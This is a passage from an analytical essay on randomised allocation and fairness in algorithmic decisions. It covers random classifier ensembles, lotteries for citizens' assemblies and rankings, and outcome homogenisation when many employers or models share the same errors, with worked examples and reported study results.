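The framework compares groups, but the patterns can also be applied to individuals' chances. Maximin and prioritarianism favour the ensemble, with chances of $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, over $C_1$, with $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. Sufficientarianism does too if the chance it counts as sufficient is above 0 and no higher than 0.5. The patterns disagree when the lender finds money to raise one woman's chance from 0.5 to 1, which would give $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1)$. Only egalitarianism counts against this change. So a person can object to giving some women no chance without thinking that everyone's chances must be equal.

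### How people react to real lotteries

Institutions sometimes use lotteries to allocate valuable things. Spiekermann mentions that, until recently, some oversubscribed degree courses at Dutch universities allocated places by lottery. In England, Brighton and Hove introduced a lottery for school places, and Saunders describes considerable public outcry.

The outcry is weak evidence about what people think is fair. People who are content with a policy rarely protest, and some protesters may have objected to losing an advantage rather than to lotteries themselves. If a school gives priority to families who live nearby, richer parents can buy a better chance by moving house. Saunders argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Excluding them takes an advantage away from parents who could afford to win an auction.

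The interviews about hiring suggest more support for a limited lottery that gives qualified candidates equal chances of being noticed. But a candidate can endorse that and still expect the recruiter to hire the best person, so this isn't support for drawing lots for the job itself.

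## Selection methods that spread chances within a group

The simplest way to spread chances is the random ensemble that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which a lender picks one of several classifiers at random to make each decision. This random choice preserves only some group fairness criteria.

### What a random ensemble preserves

Suppose the lender draws classifier $j$ with probability $p(j)$, and that this classifier accepts a share $r_j$ of the women. With $M$ classifiers, the women's expected acceptance rate is

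$$p(1)\,r_1 + p(2)\,r_2 + \dots + p(M)\,r_M.$$

If every classifier accepts men and women at the same rate, the sum is the same for men, so the ensemble also has equal acceptance rates. The same holds for true positive rates and false positive rates, because each is a count divided by a number that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the number of women who would repay.

Positive predictive value divides by the number of people accepted, which depends on the classifier. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and the lender tosses a fair coin to choose between two classifiers.

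| | Women accepted | Of whom repay | Men accepted | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10 | 9 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Second classifier | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Coin toss, on average | 30 | 19.5 (65%) | 30 | 25.5 (85%) |

Each classifier has equal predictive values for men and women, but the ensemble doesn't. Most of the women it accepts come from the less reliable classifier, and most of the men from the more reliable one.

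Conversely, unfair classifiers can form a fair ensemble. If one classifier accepts two thirds of the women and no men, and another accepts one third of the men and no women, drawing the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 gives both sexes an acceptance rate of 2/9.

This freedom can make an ensemble more accurate than any single fair classifier of the same type. In an example from the 2017 paper, a classifier can only pick a point on a line and accept everyone on one side of it. The applicants form four equal blocks along the line: women who would repay, women who would default, men who would default and men who would repay. A single classifier has equal acceptance rates only if it accepts everybody or nobody, which makes it 50% accurate. A classifier that accepts only the first block or only the last block is 75% accurate. A coin toss between these two is also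 75% accurate, and it accepts a quarter of each sex.

The gain depends on restricting each classifier to one cut-off. A rule with two cut-offs could accept both end blocks, which would classify everyone correctly and give equal acceptance rates. An ensemble's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, so it can't be more accurate than its best member. It can only be more accurate than classifiers that must meet the fairness constraint on their own.

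### One draw per person or one draw for everybody

In the 2017 ensemble, the lender draws a classifier separately for each person. Drawing one classifier for the whole batch leaves each person's chance unchanged, as it did for the four women, but the batch's outcomes can be very unfair if the individual classifiers are unfair.

Suppose one classifier accepts all the women and no men, and the other accepts all the men and no women. There are 100 applicants of each sex. If a separate coin toss picks the classifier for each person, usually between 40 and 60 women will get loans. If a single toss picks the classifier for everyone, either every woman gets a loan and no man does, or the reverse. A single toss is therefore suitable only if each classifier is fair by itself.

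A lender with a fixed budget needs to make an exact number of loans, which separate tosses don't guarantee. It can instead accept everyone above a cut-off and draw names at random from the people exactly at it. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that a rule with one cut-off per group and a fixed chance of acceptance for people at the cut-off can match any given capacity in each group.

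### Where randomising improves accuracy

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, worked out how much randomising helps when the lender may use any classifier, including one that takes account of sex. Their example, recast here in terms of loans, has four men and four women as applicants. The lender can't tell the men apart, and three of them would repay. Two of the women have a job, and one of these two would repay. The other two women have no job, and both would default.

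A deterministic classifier must accept either all the men or none of them. To accept men and women at equal rates, it must accept all eight applicants or nobody, and it makes four errors either way. A randomised classifier can accept the two women with jobs and give each man a one-half chance. Both acceptance rates are then 50%, with three expected errors.

Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to equalise acceptance rates is to use a separate cut-off for each group. Agarwal and Deshpande extend this to rules that can randomise at the cut-off, and work out what share of each ranked group the lender should accept. If the lender accepts a further share $k$ of the applicants, drawn equally from the top of both remaining lists, the error rate changes by $k(1-2S)$, where $S$ is the average probability that these applicants repay. So the lender should continue until $S$ drops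 below one half. In the example, the lender stops after the first 50%, because the next men in line repay 75% of the time and the next women never do, which averages 37.5%.

A classifier of this kind has to randomise among at most one set of identical applicants in each group, those at the margin. If every applicant has a different score, almost nobody's decision is random. Similar results hold for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Accuracy therefore gives a lender very little reason to spread chances widely, so the case for doing so must rest mainly on what people with equal claims are owed.

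Requiring equal true positive rates can still force something close to a lottery when loans are scarce. Suppose a lender has 100 loans for two groups of 500 people, each with 100 qualified members. The lender can identify the qualified members of the first group perfectly, but can't tell the members of the second group apart. To equalise the true positive rates, it must give about 17 loans to qualified members of the first group and about 83 to members of the second group at random. Only about 33 qualified people get a loan, instead of the 100 who would if the lender ignored the second group.

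Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from this criterion has no upper limit. They propose a milder version that caps the number of qualified people counted in each group at the number the lender could reach by giving that group every place. In this example, this version splits the places evenly and reaches 60 qualified people.

### Similar people with different odds

Equalised odds requires more randomising because two error rates have to match across groups. Each threshold on a score gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and often no set of thresholds gives every group the same pair. Hardt and colleagues solve this by setting two thresholds for a group. The lender accepts everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and gives everyone in between the same fixed chance of acceptance.

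Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, show how this affects individual borrowers in American credit data. White applicants with credit scores of 49.5 and 25 both get a 50% chance of a loan, although the one who scores 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant who scores 24.5 gets no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scores 25.

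They also object to a difference between groups. Some white applicants have a 50% chance and some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, but nobody in either group can get the chance offered in the other. Their proposed criterion, equalised individual odds, rules this out. If $\phi_a(r)$ is the chance of a loan for a member of group $a$ with score $r$, then for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$ and every score $r$ there must be a score $r'$ with

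$$\phi_a(r) = \phi_b(r').$$

Small and colleagues call this a relatively weak notion of fairness, and it gives an odd result for the four men and four women of 2017. $C_1$ satisfies it because both sexes have chances of 0 and 1, while the ensemble violates it because every woman has a chance of one half and no man does. The criterion depends only on which chances occur in each group, not on how many people have them, so it does not measure how evenly a group's chances are spread.

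Their repair is more useful. It replaces the fixed chance with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. Let $x$ be a score's position between the thresholds, from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the average chance over that range. The simplest curve consists of two straight lines:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p\,x}{1-p} & \text{if } x \le 1-p, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{(1-p)(1-x)}{p} & \text{if } x > 1-p. \end{cases}$$

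When $p$ is one half, this is a single line from 0 to 1. Applicants aren't spread evenly over the scores, so the thresholds and $p$ must be refitted to make the error rates match.

On the credit data, the curves changed accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points and kept the error rates almost exactly equal. Depending on the curve, the white applicant who scores 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scores 25. With the smoothest curve, one extra point of credit score changes a white applicant's chance by at most about 3 percentage points and a black applicant's by at most about 9.

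However, Hispanic applicants keep a single threshold, at 30, because the scores predict worst for them and the other groups have to match their error rates. A Hispanic applicant just below the threshold has no chance of a loan and one just above it is certain to get one, which is the kind of jump the curves are meant to remove. The four groups together also still fail the paper's own criterion, because no Hispanic applicant can have a chance between 0 and 1.

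A rising curve is a random ensemble, because the lender could get the same chances by drawing a cut-off at random for each applicant, with $\phi(x)$ as the probability that the cut-off is no higher than $x$. According to the 2017 paper, such a draw treats people near a boundary more alike and makes the system harder to game. An applicant who wants to be nearly certain of a loan has to be well above the likely cut-offs.

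### Citizens' assemblies

The most developed use of these ideas is choosing members of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a question of public policy. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, and a small share volunteer. A selection algorithm then draws the panel from the volunteers, subject to quotas for sex, age, education and other features. The quotas correct for groups that volunteer too often or too rarely.

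Quotas can make equal chances impossible. Suppose three women and six men volunteer for a panel, and only one of them, a woman, is under 30. The panel must have two women and two men, including at least one person under 30. The young woman is certain of a place. If the other two women have equal chances of the second women's place, each has a chance of 1/2. If the men have equal chances of the two men's places, each has a chance of 1/3. Without quotas, everyone could have had a chance of 4/9.

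Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, designed a method that makes chances as equal as the quotas allow. Let $\lambda(P)$ be the probability of choosing panel $P$, for every panel that meets the quotas. A volunteer's chance is the total probability of the panels that include them:

$$\pi_i = \sum_{P \text{ containing } i} \lambda(P).$$

Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses the probabilities so that the smallest chance is as large as possible. Among the solutions that achieve this, it makes the second smallest as large as possible, and so on. In the example, the six men share two places, so the smallest chance can't exceed one third. The two older women have the next smallest chance, at one half each.

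Real pools allow far too many panels to list. LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for those, and then looks for a new panel that would improve the result most. It repeats this until no new panel would help. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a small set of panels is always enough. Four panels will do in the example, out of the 30 that meet the quotas:

| Panel | Probability |
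|---|---|
| Young woman, second woman, men 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| Young woman, second woman, men 3 and 4 | 1/6 |
| Young woman, third woman, men 3 and 4 | 1/6 |
| Young woman, third woman, men 5 and 6 | 1/3 |

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the algorithm that a large British organiser, the Sortition Foundation, had used before. LEGACY picks members one at a time and is designed only to avoid breaking a quota. These are four of the ten real panels they tested.

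| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Chance if equal | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

On the typical panel, 46% of the volunteers had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN also lowered the Gini index of these chances by 5 to 16 percentage points on every panel except the MASS LBP panel, whose quotas were loose.

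This is a real case of the problem the 2017 paper described. LEGACY met every quota, so each listed group had its proper share of places, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance, mostly people with several features that were overrepresented among the volunteers. On the one panel where Flanigan and colleagues checked combinations of two features, such as young women, the two algorithms represented these smaller groups about equally well, so an audit of pairs of traits would probably have missed the difference in individual chances.

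LEXIMIN equalises chances only among people who have already volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues considered whether people with low chances of selection might make up for them by volunteering more often. On the typical panel, they would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of those invited say yes. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) measures each person's chance of getting from the population onto the panel. In its experiment, an algorithm of the older kind gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. Chances also depend on who is invited, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies how many letters to send to each municipality in Germany.

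### Equal chances on very different panels

In the four-panel solution, men 1 and 2 always serve together, and never with the third woman. This pattern is not visible in the volunteers' individual chances. If all 30 panels were equally likely, everyone would have the same chance, but each man could serve with any other man and with either of the older women.

De Azevedo and Gölz (*Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026) make this wider spread the goal. Their basic method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. The algorithm does this by counting the valid panels efficiently, because redrawing names at random until a panel met the quotas would take far too long. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

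Making all panels equally likely doesn't generally make individual chances as equal as possible, although it did in the small example. On the 47 cases that every method could handle, the average Gini index was 0.44 for LEXIMIN, 0.48 for equally likely panels and 0.51 for LEGACY. LEXIMIN's lead over LEGACY was larger in the 2021 study, where the typical improvement was 12 points. A second version of the new method keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances and spreads them over as many panels as possible, but it finished in only 48 cases.

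The wider spread also helped groups that no quota protected. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one feature, such as age, panels chosen by their method were more likely to meet those quotas by chance than panels chosen by LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN often could not produce a panel that met them.

Volunteers report their own features, so they can lie about them. If the second woman in the example claims to be under 30, the quota no longer reserves a place for the woman who really is. Each woman's chance becomes two thirds, so the lie raises the second woman's chance from one half. In large pools, liars can sometimes raise their chances under LEXIMIN from almost nothing to near certainty. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces this weakness to the way LEXIMIN raises low chances without limiting high ones, which lets a few people's chances become very high. Limiting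 only the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance of selection. GOLDILOCKS, an algorithm now in use, is designed to avoid both very low and very high chances, and its average Gini index was almost the same as LEXIMIN's.

### Sharing the cost of a quota in a ranking

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) applies the same principle to ranked lists, such as candidates in a recruiter's search results. Suppose four men and four women are ranked by merit, and the men hold places 1, 2, 4 and 5. A fairness rule requires at least two women in the first four places and at least three in the first six. The best places the men can hold are then 1, 2, 5 and 7, so they lose three places in total.

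The usual solution keeps the best candidates as high as possible, so the fourth-placed candidate drops one place and the fifth drops two. In any single ranking, someone must drop at least two places. Choosing at random among four rankings can share the loss equally, as the table shows for the men.

| Place by merit | Best single ranking | Ranking 1 (prob. 1/4) | Ranking 2 (1/2) | Ranking 3 (1/16) | Ranking 4 (3/16) | Average place |
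|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5.75 |

(The paper prints the last two candidates of ranking 2 in the opposite order, which would cost the weakest man 1.25 places instead of the stated 0.75.)

Each man loses three quarters of a place on average. The paper proves that under the fairest draw, a better qualified member of a group never has a worse expected position than a less qualified member. An individual ranking can still reverse their order, and the weakest of the four men comes first with probability 3/16.

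The gap between a candidate's expected and actual position matters less when the system produces many rankings. A recruiting site can draw a new random ranking for every search, and each candidate's average position will soon be close to its expected value. A university that ranks its applicants only once gives them a chance at a good position, but no later rankings to even out the results.

The experiments used the scores of 1,000 men and 1,000 women in an Indian engineering entrance exam, where only four women were in the top 100. Under the strictest rule, which required about 30% women at every point in the list, the best single ranking moved someone down 358 places, while the worst expected loss under the draw was 186 places. A standard measure of overall ranking quality was less than 1% lower. Among law school applicants, where men's and women's scores were much more alike, the worst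 loss fell from 10 places to about 5.5.

### Lotteries for some of the places

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from Broome's theory of claims instead of a quota. They require that a stronger claim always bring a greater chance of selection, and that everyone with a claim have some chance. Drawing names one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the remaining people's claims, satisfies both conditions.

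To meet Hooker's objection that very strong claims shouldn't be put at risk, they also propose a partial lottery. It gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the remaining places among those near the margin. The table applies these methods to the five women who want two loans, again taking each woman's probability of repaying as the strength of her claim.

| | Anna | Beth | Clara | Dora | Emma | Expected share of loans repaid |
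|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Choose the best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Partial lottery | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| Weighted draw for both loans | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Equal chances | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |

The partial lottery sacrifices little because Beth and Clara are closest to the margin. But it leaves Dora and Emma with no chance of selection, so it meets the two conditions only for the people in the draw.

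Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on records of about 78,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, aiming to identify the 44% who would still be out of work after a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the choices were correct. Giving half the places to the people at highest risk and drawing lots for the other half lowered this by only about 0.8%. The drop was small because the predictions were weak, and people on either side of the cut-off differed little in their actual risk. A lottery would reduce accuracy more if the predictions were better or there were fewer places.

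In another version, the lottery covers people whom similar models rank differently. The researchers trained 11 models on different halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place. The others entered a draw, weighted by the number of models that had ranked them there. This is close to the 2017 ensemble, but with a fixed number of places. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lot and lowered the share of correct choices from 64.3% to 64.1%. Allocating the same number of places by lot among people near the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%.

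Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries, because each defendant should be judged individually, not in comparison with others. They also reject the idea that human inconsistency already provides enough randomness. Judges disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, but nothing ensures that this inconsistency gives people chances in line with their claims, and prejudice often concentrates the bad results on the same groups.

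### Repeat applications, reasons and proof of the draw

A randomised rule can give the same person different answers on different days, a drawback that Agarwal and Deshpande mention. If an applicant has a 20% chance of acceptance and the lender makes a new draw each time, applying five times raises her chance of at least one acceptance to 67%. Persistent people then do better than others with equal claims. The lender can prevent this by giving each applicant a random number between 0 and 1, keeping it for a year, and accepting her only if the number is below her chance of acceptance. Applying again then helps only if that chance has improved. However, someone who draws a high number is at a disadvantage all year.

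Refusals are also harder to explain, because the lender has to tell an applicant both why her chance was 40% and that the draw went against her. With rising curves like those of Small and colleagues, the lender can at least advise applicants between the thresholds to improve their scores, since a better score always raises their chance. Under the fixed chance, a white applicant could raise her score from 25 to 49 and gain nothing. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* suggests that people with stronger claims could object to a draw that gives everyone above a minimum the same chance, because it fails to express equal respect for their claims.

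The loser also needs some assurance that the draw took place, because a refusal looks the same whether the lender tossed a coin or favoured a friend. To provide this assurance, organisers of an assembly in Michigan turned LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits live, and volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) found this approach workable on other real panels. García-Soriano and Bonchi likewise suggest publishing the possible rankings with their probabilities before drawing one in public.

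Such a list is less suitable for the method that makes all valid panels equally likely, because the list can include only a tiny fraction of them. For a pool of 1,000 volunteers, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate that a random list of 10,000 panels would almost certainly keep everyone's chance of selection within 2.5 percentage points of what it would be if all valid panels were included. That margin is wide when many volunteers have a chance of only 3% or 4%.

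A lender also has to keep its applicants' names and scores private. It could publish its rule, give each applicant a private number in advance, and use digits from a public lottery to decide. Each applicant could then check her own result, but only an auditor with access to all the files could check that the lender had applied the same rule to everyone.

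## When the same people are refused again and again

A fair draw settles one decision, but most people looking for work apply to several employers. Suppose the same women apply to ten employers, and each employer interviews half of them. If all ten run the same deterministic classifier on the same applications, they refuse the same women, and half get no interview anywhere. If each woman instead has an independent 0.5 chance at every employer, the share with no interview is $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024.

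An auditor who checks the employers one at a time can't tell these cases apart, because each employer accepts 50% of women in both. If the shared classifier accepts half of the qualified women and half of the unqualified ones, the other group rates match too.

Measuring the spread of chances at each employer doesn't reveal the difference either. Ten unrelated deterministic classifiers would also leave only about one woman in 1,024 without an interview, but each woman's chance at each employer would still be 0 or 1, as it is with the shared classifier. The difference appears only when each woman's results are added up across employers. At $\alpha = 2$, the generalised entropy index of the number of interviews per woman is 0.5 with the shared classifier and 0.05 with independent decisions.

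A random ensemble solves the problem only if each employer draws a classifier separately. If a software vendor draws one classifier per applicant and uses it for all ten employers, a woman with a 0.5 chance of being accepted still has a 0.5 chance of ten refusals.

### Comparing refusals with independence

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people on the receiving end. They call it outcome homogenisation when particular people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. If decision-maker $i$ refuses a share $f_i$ of people, their measure for $k$ decision-makers is

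$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ refuse the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}.$$

The denominator is the rate of total refusal expected if the decisions were independent, so $H = 1$ when they are. For the ten employers with a shared classifier, $H$ is 0.5 divided by 1/1,024, or 512.

$H$ can be high even when few people are refused everywhere. If the ten employers shared a classifier that accepted 90% of women, only 10% would be refused everywhere, but $H$ would be a billion. If it accepted 10%, then 90% would be refused everywhere, but $H$ would be only 2.6. So $H$ is best reported together with the share of people who are refused everywhere.

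A version for groups replaces each person's results with the average for their group. If men and women are both accepted half the time, the group version equals 1 even when the individual version is 512.

The measure counts only people who fail everywhere, because Bommasani and colleagues think the harm has a threshold. Being turned down for one job is normal, but they argue, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that someone shut out of all work, education or credit can't take part in society as an equal.

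They expected $H$ to rise when systems share components, such as training data, even if the finished systems differ. To test this, they trained models for different tasks on German credit records and on US census data. The census models predicted people's employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance coverage. A "failure" here was a wrong prediction, not a refusal. In one condition they trained all the models on data from the same people, and in the other they trained each model on data from different people in the same population.

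Sharing the training data generally raised $H$, while the models' error rates stayed almost the same. On the census data, however, sharing sometimes left $H$ about the same or lowered it. $H$ was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of the effect.

Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. For photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models built on a shared foundation model, contrary to the prediction. For text, the adaptation method that changed the foundation model least gave the highest $H$, as predicted.

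### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied products already on sale. They used eleven datasets covering three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each task they compared three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

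On every dataset, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, for example, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%, which makes $H$ about 4.9.

When a system improved from one year to the next, it did little for the cases that both its rivals also got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's system for judging Chinese restaurant reviews corrected 78 such cases in a year and got 78 new ones wrong.

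On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes even more often, relative to what would be expected if their errors were independent, than two computer models did. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for the darskest skin tones and 1.5 points less often for the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two models and two doctors provide only weak evidence about models or doctors in general, but the results show that replacing software with people does not necessarily make outcomes more varied.

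### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each position, a model compared the applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a refusal because employers with thousands of applications rarely go back to applicants who weren't recommended.

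Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were refused by all four. If refusals were independent, the figure would be roughly 3%, given the average refusal rate of about 42%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were refused by all ten. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's refusal rate, was lower than the observed rate at every number of applications.

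Very few of these applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. Most of the repeated refusals came from different models scoring the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total refusals there closely matched what independent decisions would produce, so they suggest that the excess may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and that alone makes some collect more refusals than others.

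The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the simulation limited people to models that applicants like them had faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being refused every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

Hiring tools built on language models could have the same problem even if employers buy them from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

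They then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were independent. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much more accurate, so if the trend has continued, the errors of today's models are even more alike.

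### Refusals that people deserve

An employer can object that the same people get refused because they are less qualified. This objection is strong because $H$ rises whenever applicants differ, even if no two employers share anything.

Suppose half the women are qualified, and each employer accepts 90% of the qualified women and 10% of the unqualified women. The employers might make their mistakes independently or share one classifier.

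| | Women refused by all ten | $H$ | Qualified women refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 17% | 179 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Shared classifier | 50% | 512 | 10% |

Every employer has the same acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in both rows. Both values of $H$ look alarming, but only the shared classifier causes qualified women to be rejected by every employer.

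To tell the two apart, a researcher needs records that track each person across employers, and a measure of qualification that doesn't come from the screening tool and that covers the people the tool screened out. The researcher can then calculate $H$ separately among equally qualified people. In the example, $H$ is 1 for qualified women if mistakes are independent, and a billion if the employers share a classifier. Real measures of qualification will be rough, so $H$ will stay somewhat above 1 in either case. If it falls towards 1 as the measure improves, qualification is probably the explanation.

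Learning about people whom everyone refused is the difficult part. Employers could interview a random sample of them without telling the interviewers what the tool had recommended. A partial lottery for places, like the one Jain and colleagues tested on unemployment records, would provide similar data as a by-product. Checking against a second vendor's model is a poor substitute, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

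No study has yet done this for hiring. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't show how many of the people refused everywhere would have done the job well.

Toups and colleagues came closer, because their data include correct answers. A shared error can't be a deserved refusal, but the case may still be hard for anyone to judge. The two models' errors on skin lesions were almost exactly independent where both dermatologists were right, but the models tended to fail together where both dermatologists were wrong. In the face data, all three systems failed more often on pictures that human labellers disagreed about, but the systems also failed on some that were clear to nearly everyone. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, so it probably accounts for some of the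 shared failures but not all.

### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a different objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are two jobs and three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job however the employers choose. Suppose employer 1 picks first and employer 2 picks from the remaining two. If they share one randomly chosen ranking, candidate C gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. If each has its own randomly chosen ranking, C gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the risk is one third in both cases.

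In the example with ten employers, women who get ten interviews can take only one job, so the other employers will have to go further down their lists. Hedden and Raghavan therefore doubt that being screened out by every employer matters much, since an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

Their argument is convincing for jobs, at least when the number of vacancies is fixed, but not for every benefit. Understanding one customer doesn't stop a speech recognition system from understanding another, and a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for the next. In such cases, shared errors do increase the number of people left without the benefit.

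A shared algorithm affects who gets jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when all employers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. Simulations by Kim and colleagues only partly support this. Employers hired the fewest of the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen language model. But employers using the latest model from each of several companies did better than those choosing at random among all 20 models, because accuracy made up for some loss of variety.

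Applicants may also gain from a shared model. In the same simulations, those who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the best-rated people could choose among several offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when employers shared a model, and about seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people who have time to send many applications.

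Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose employer 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and employer 2 ranks them C, B, A. Employer 1 hires A and employer 2 hires C. If both rankings reverse the next year, employer 1 hires C, employer 2 hires A, and B is again left out. With one shared ranking, the person ranked last in the first year would get a job after the reversal.

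### Long-run averages and ergodicity

Refusals can also repeat over time. The long-run "equal impact" of Zhou and colleagues applies here, and it compares individuals rather than groups. It requires everyone's average result to settle at the same value, wherever they started.

Suppose women apply for credit every year, and the lender accepts half of them in the first year. It could then follow either of two rules:

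- Repeat: give each woman the same answer as last year, for ever.
- Mix: give a woman a 0.8 chance if she was accepted last year and a 0.2 chance if she was refused.

The women's expected acceptance rate is 50% every year under both rules. But under the repeating rule, half of the women have a long-run acceptance rate of 100% and the other half have a rate of 0%. Under the mixing rule, every woman's rate approaches 50%. Women accepted in the first year are 60 percentage points more likely than the others to be accepted in the second year, but by the sixth year this gap is below 8 points.

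A system is ergodic, roughly, if chance events eventually wipe out the effect of where it started, so that long-run averages are the same from any starting point. The mixing rule is ergodic and the repeating rule isn't.

Ergodicity is necessary for the criterion but not sufficient. Suppose the lender accepts one woman with a probability of only 0.4 after an acceptance and 0.1 after a refusal. Her average doesn't depend on her first result either, but it settles at 1/7 instead of 1/2. Zhou and colleagues also offer a weaker version, which requires equal averages only among people who are alike in some non-protected respect, such as income. This allows for differences in qualification, provided someone can specify which traits count.

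The criterion doesn't depend on how high the average is, so a lender that refuses everyone forever satisfies it. It also sets no deadline, so the guarantee is of little use to a woman whose average will take 40 years to recover.

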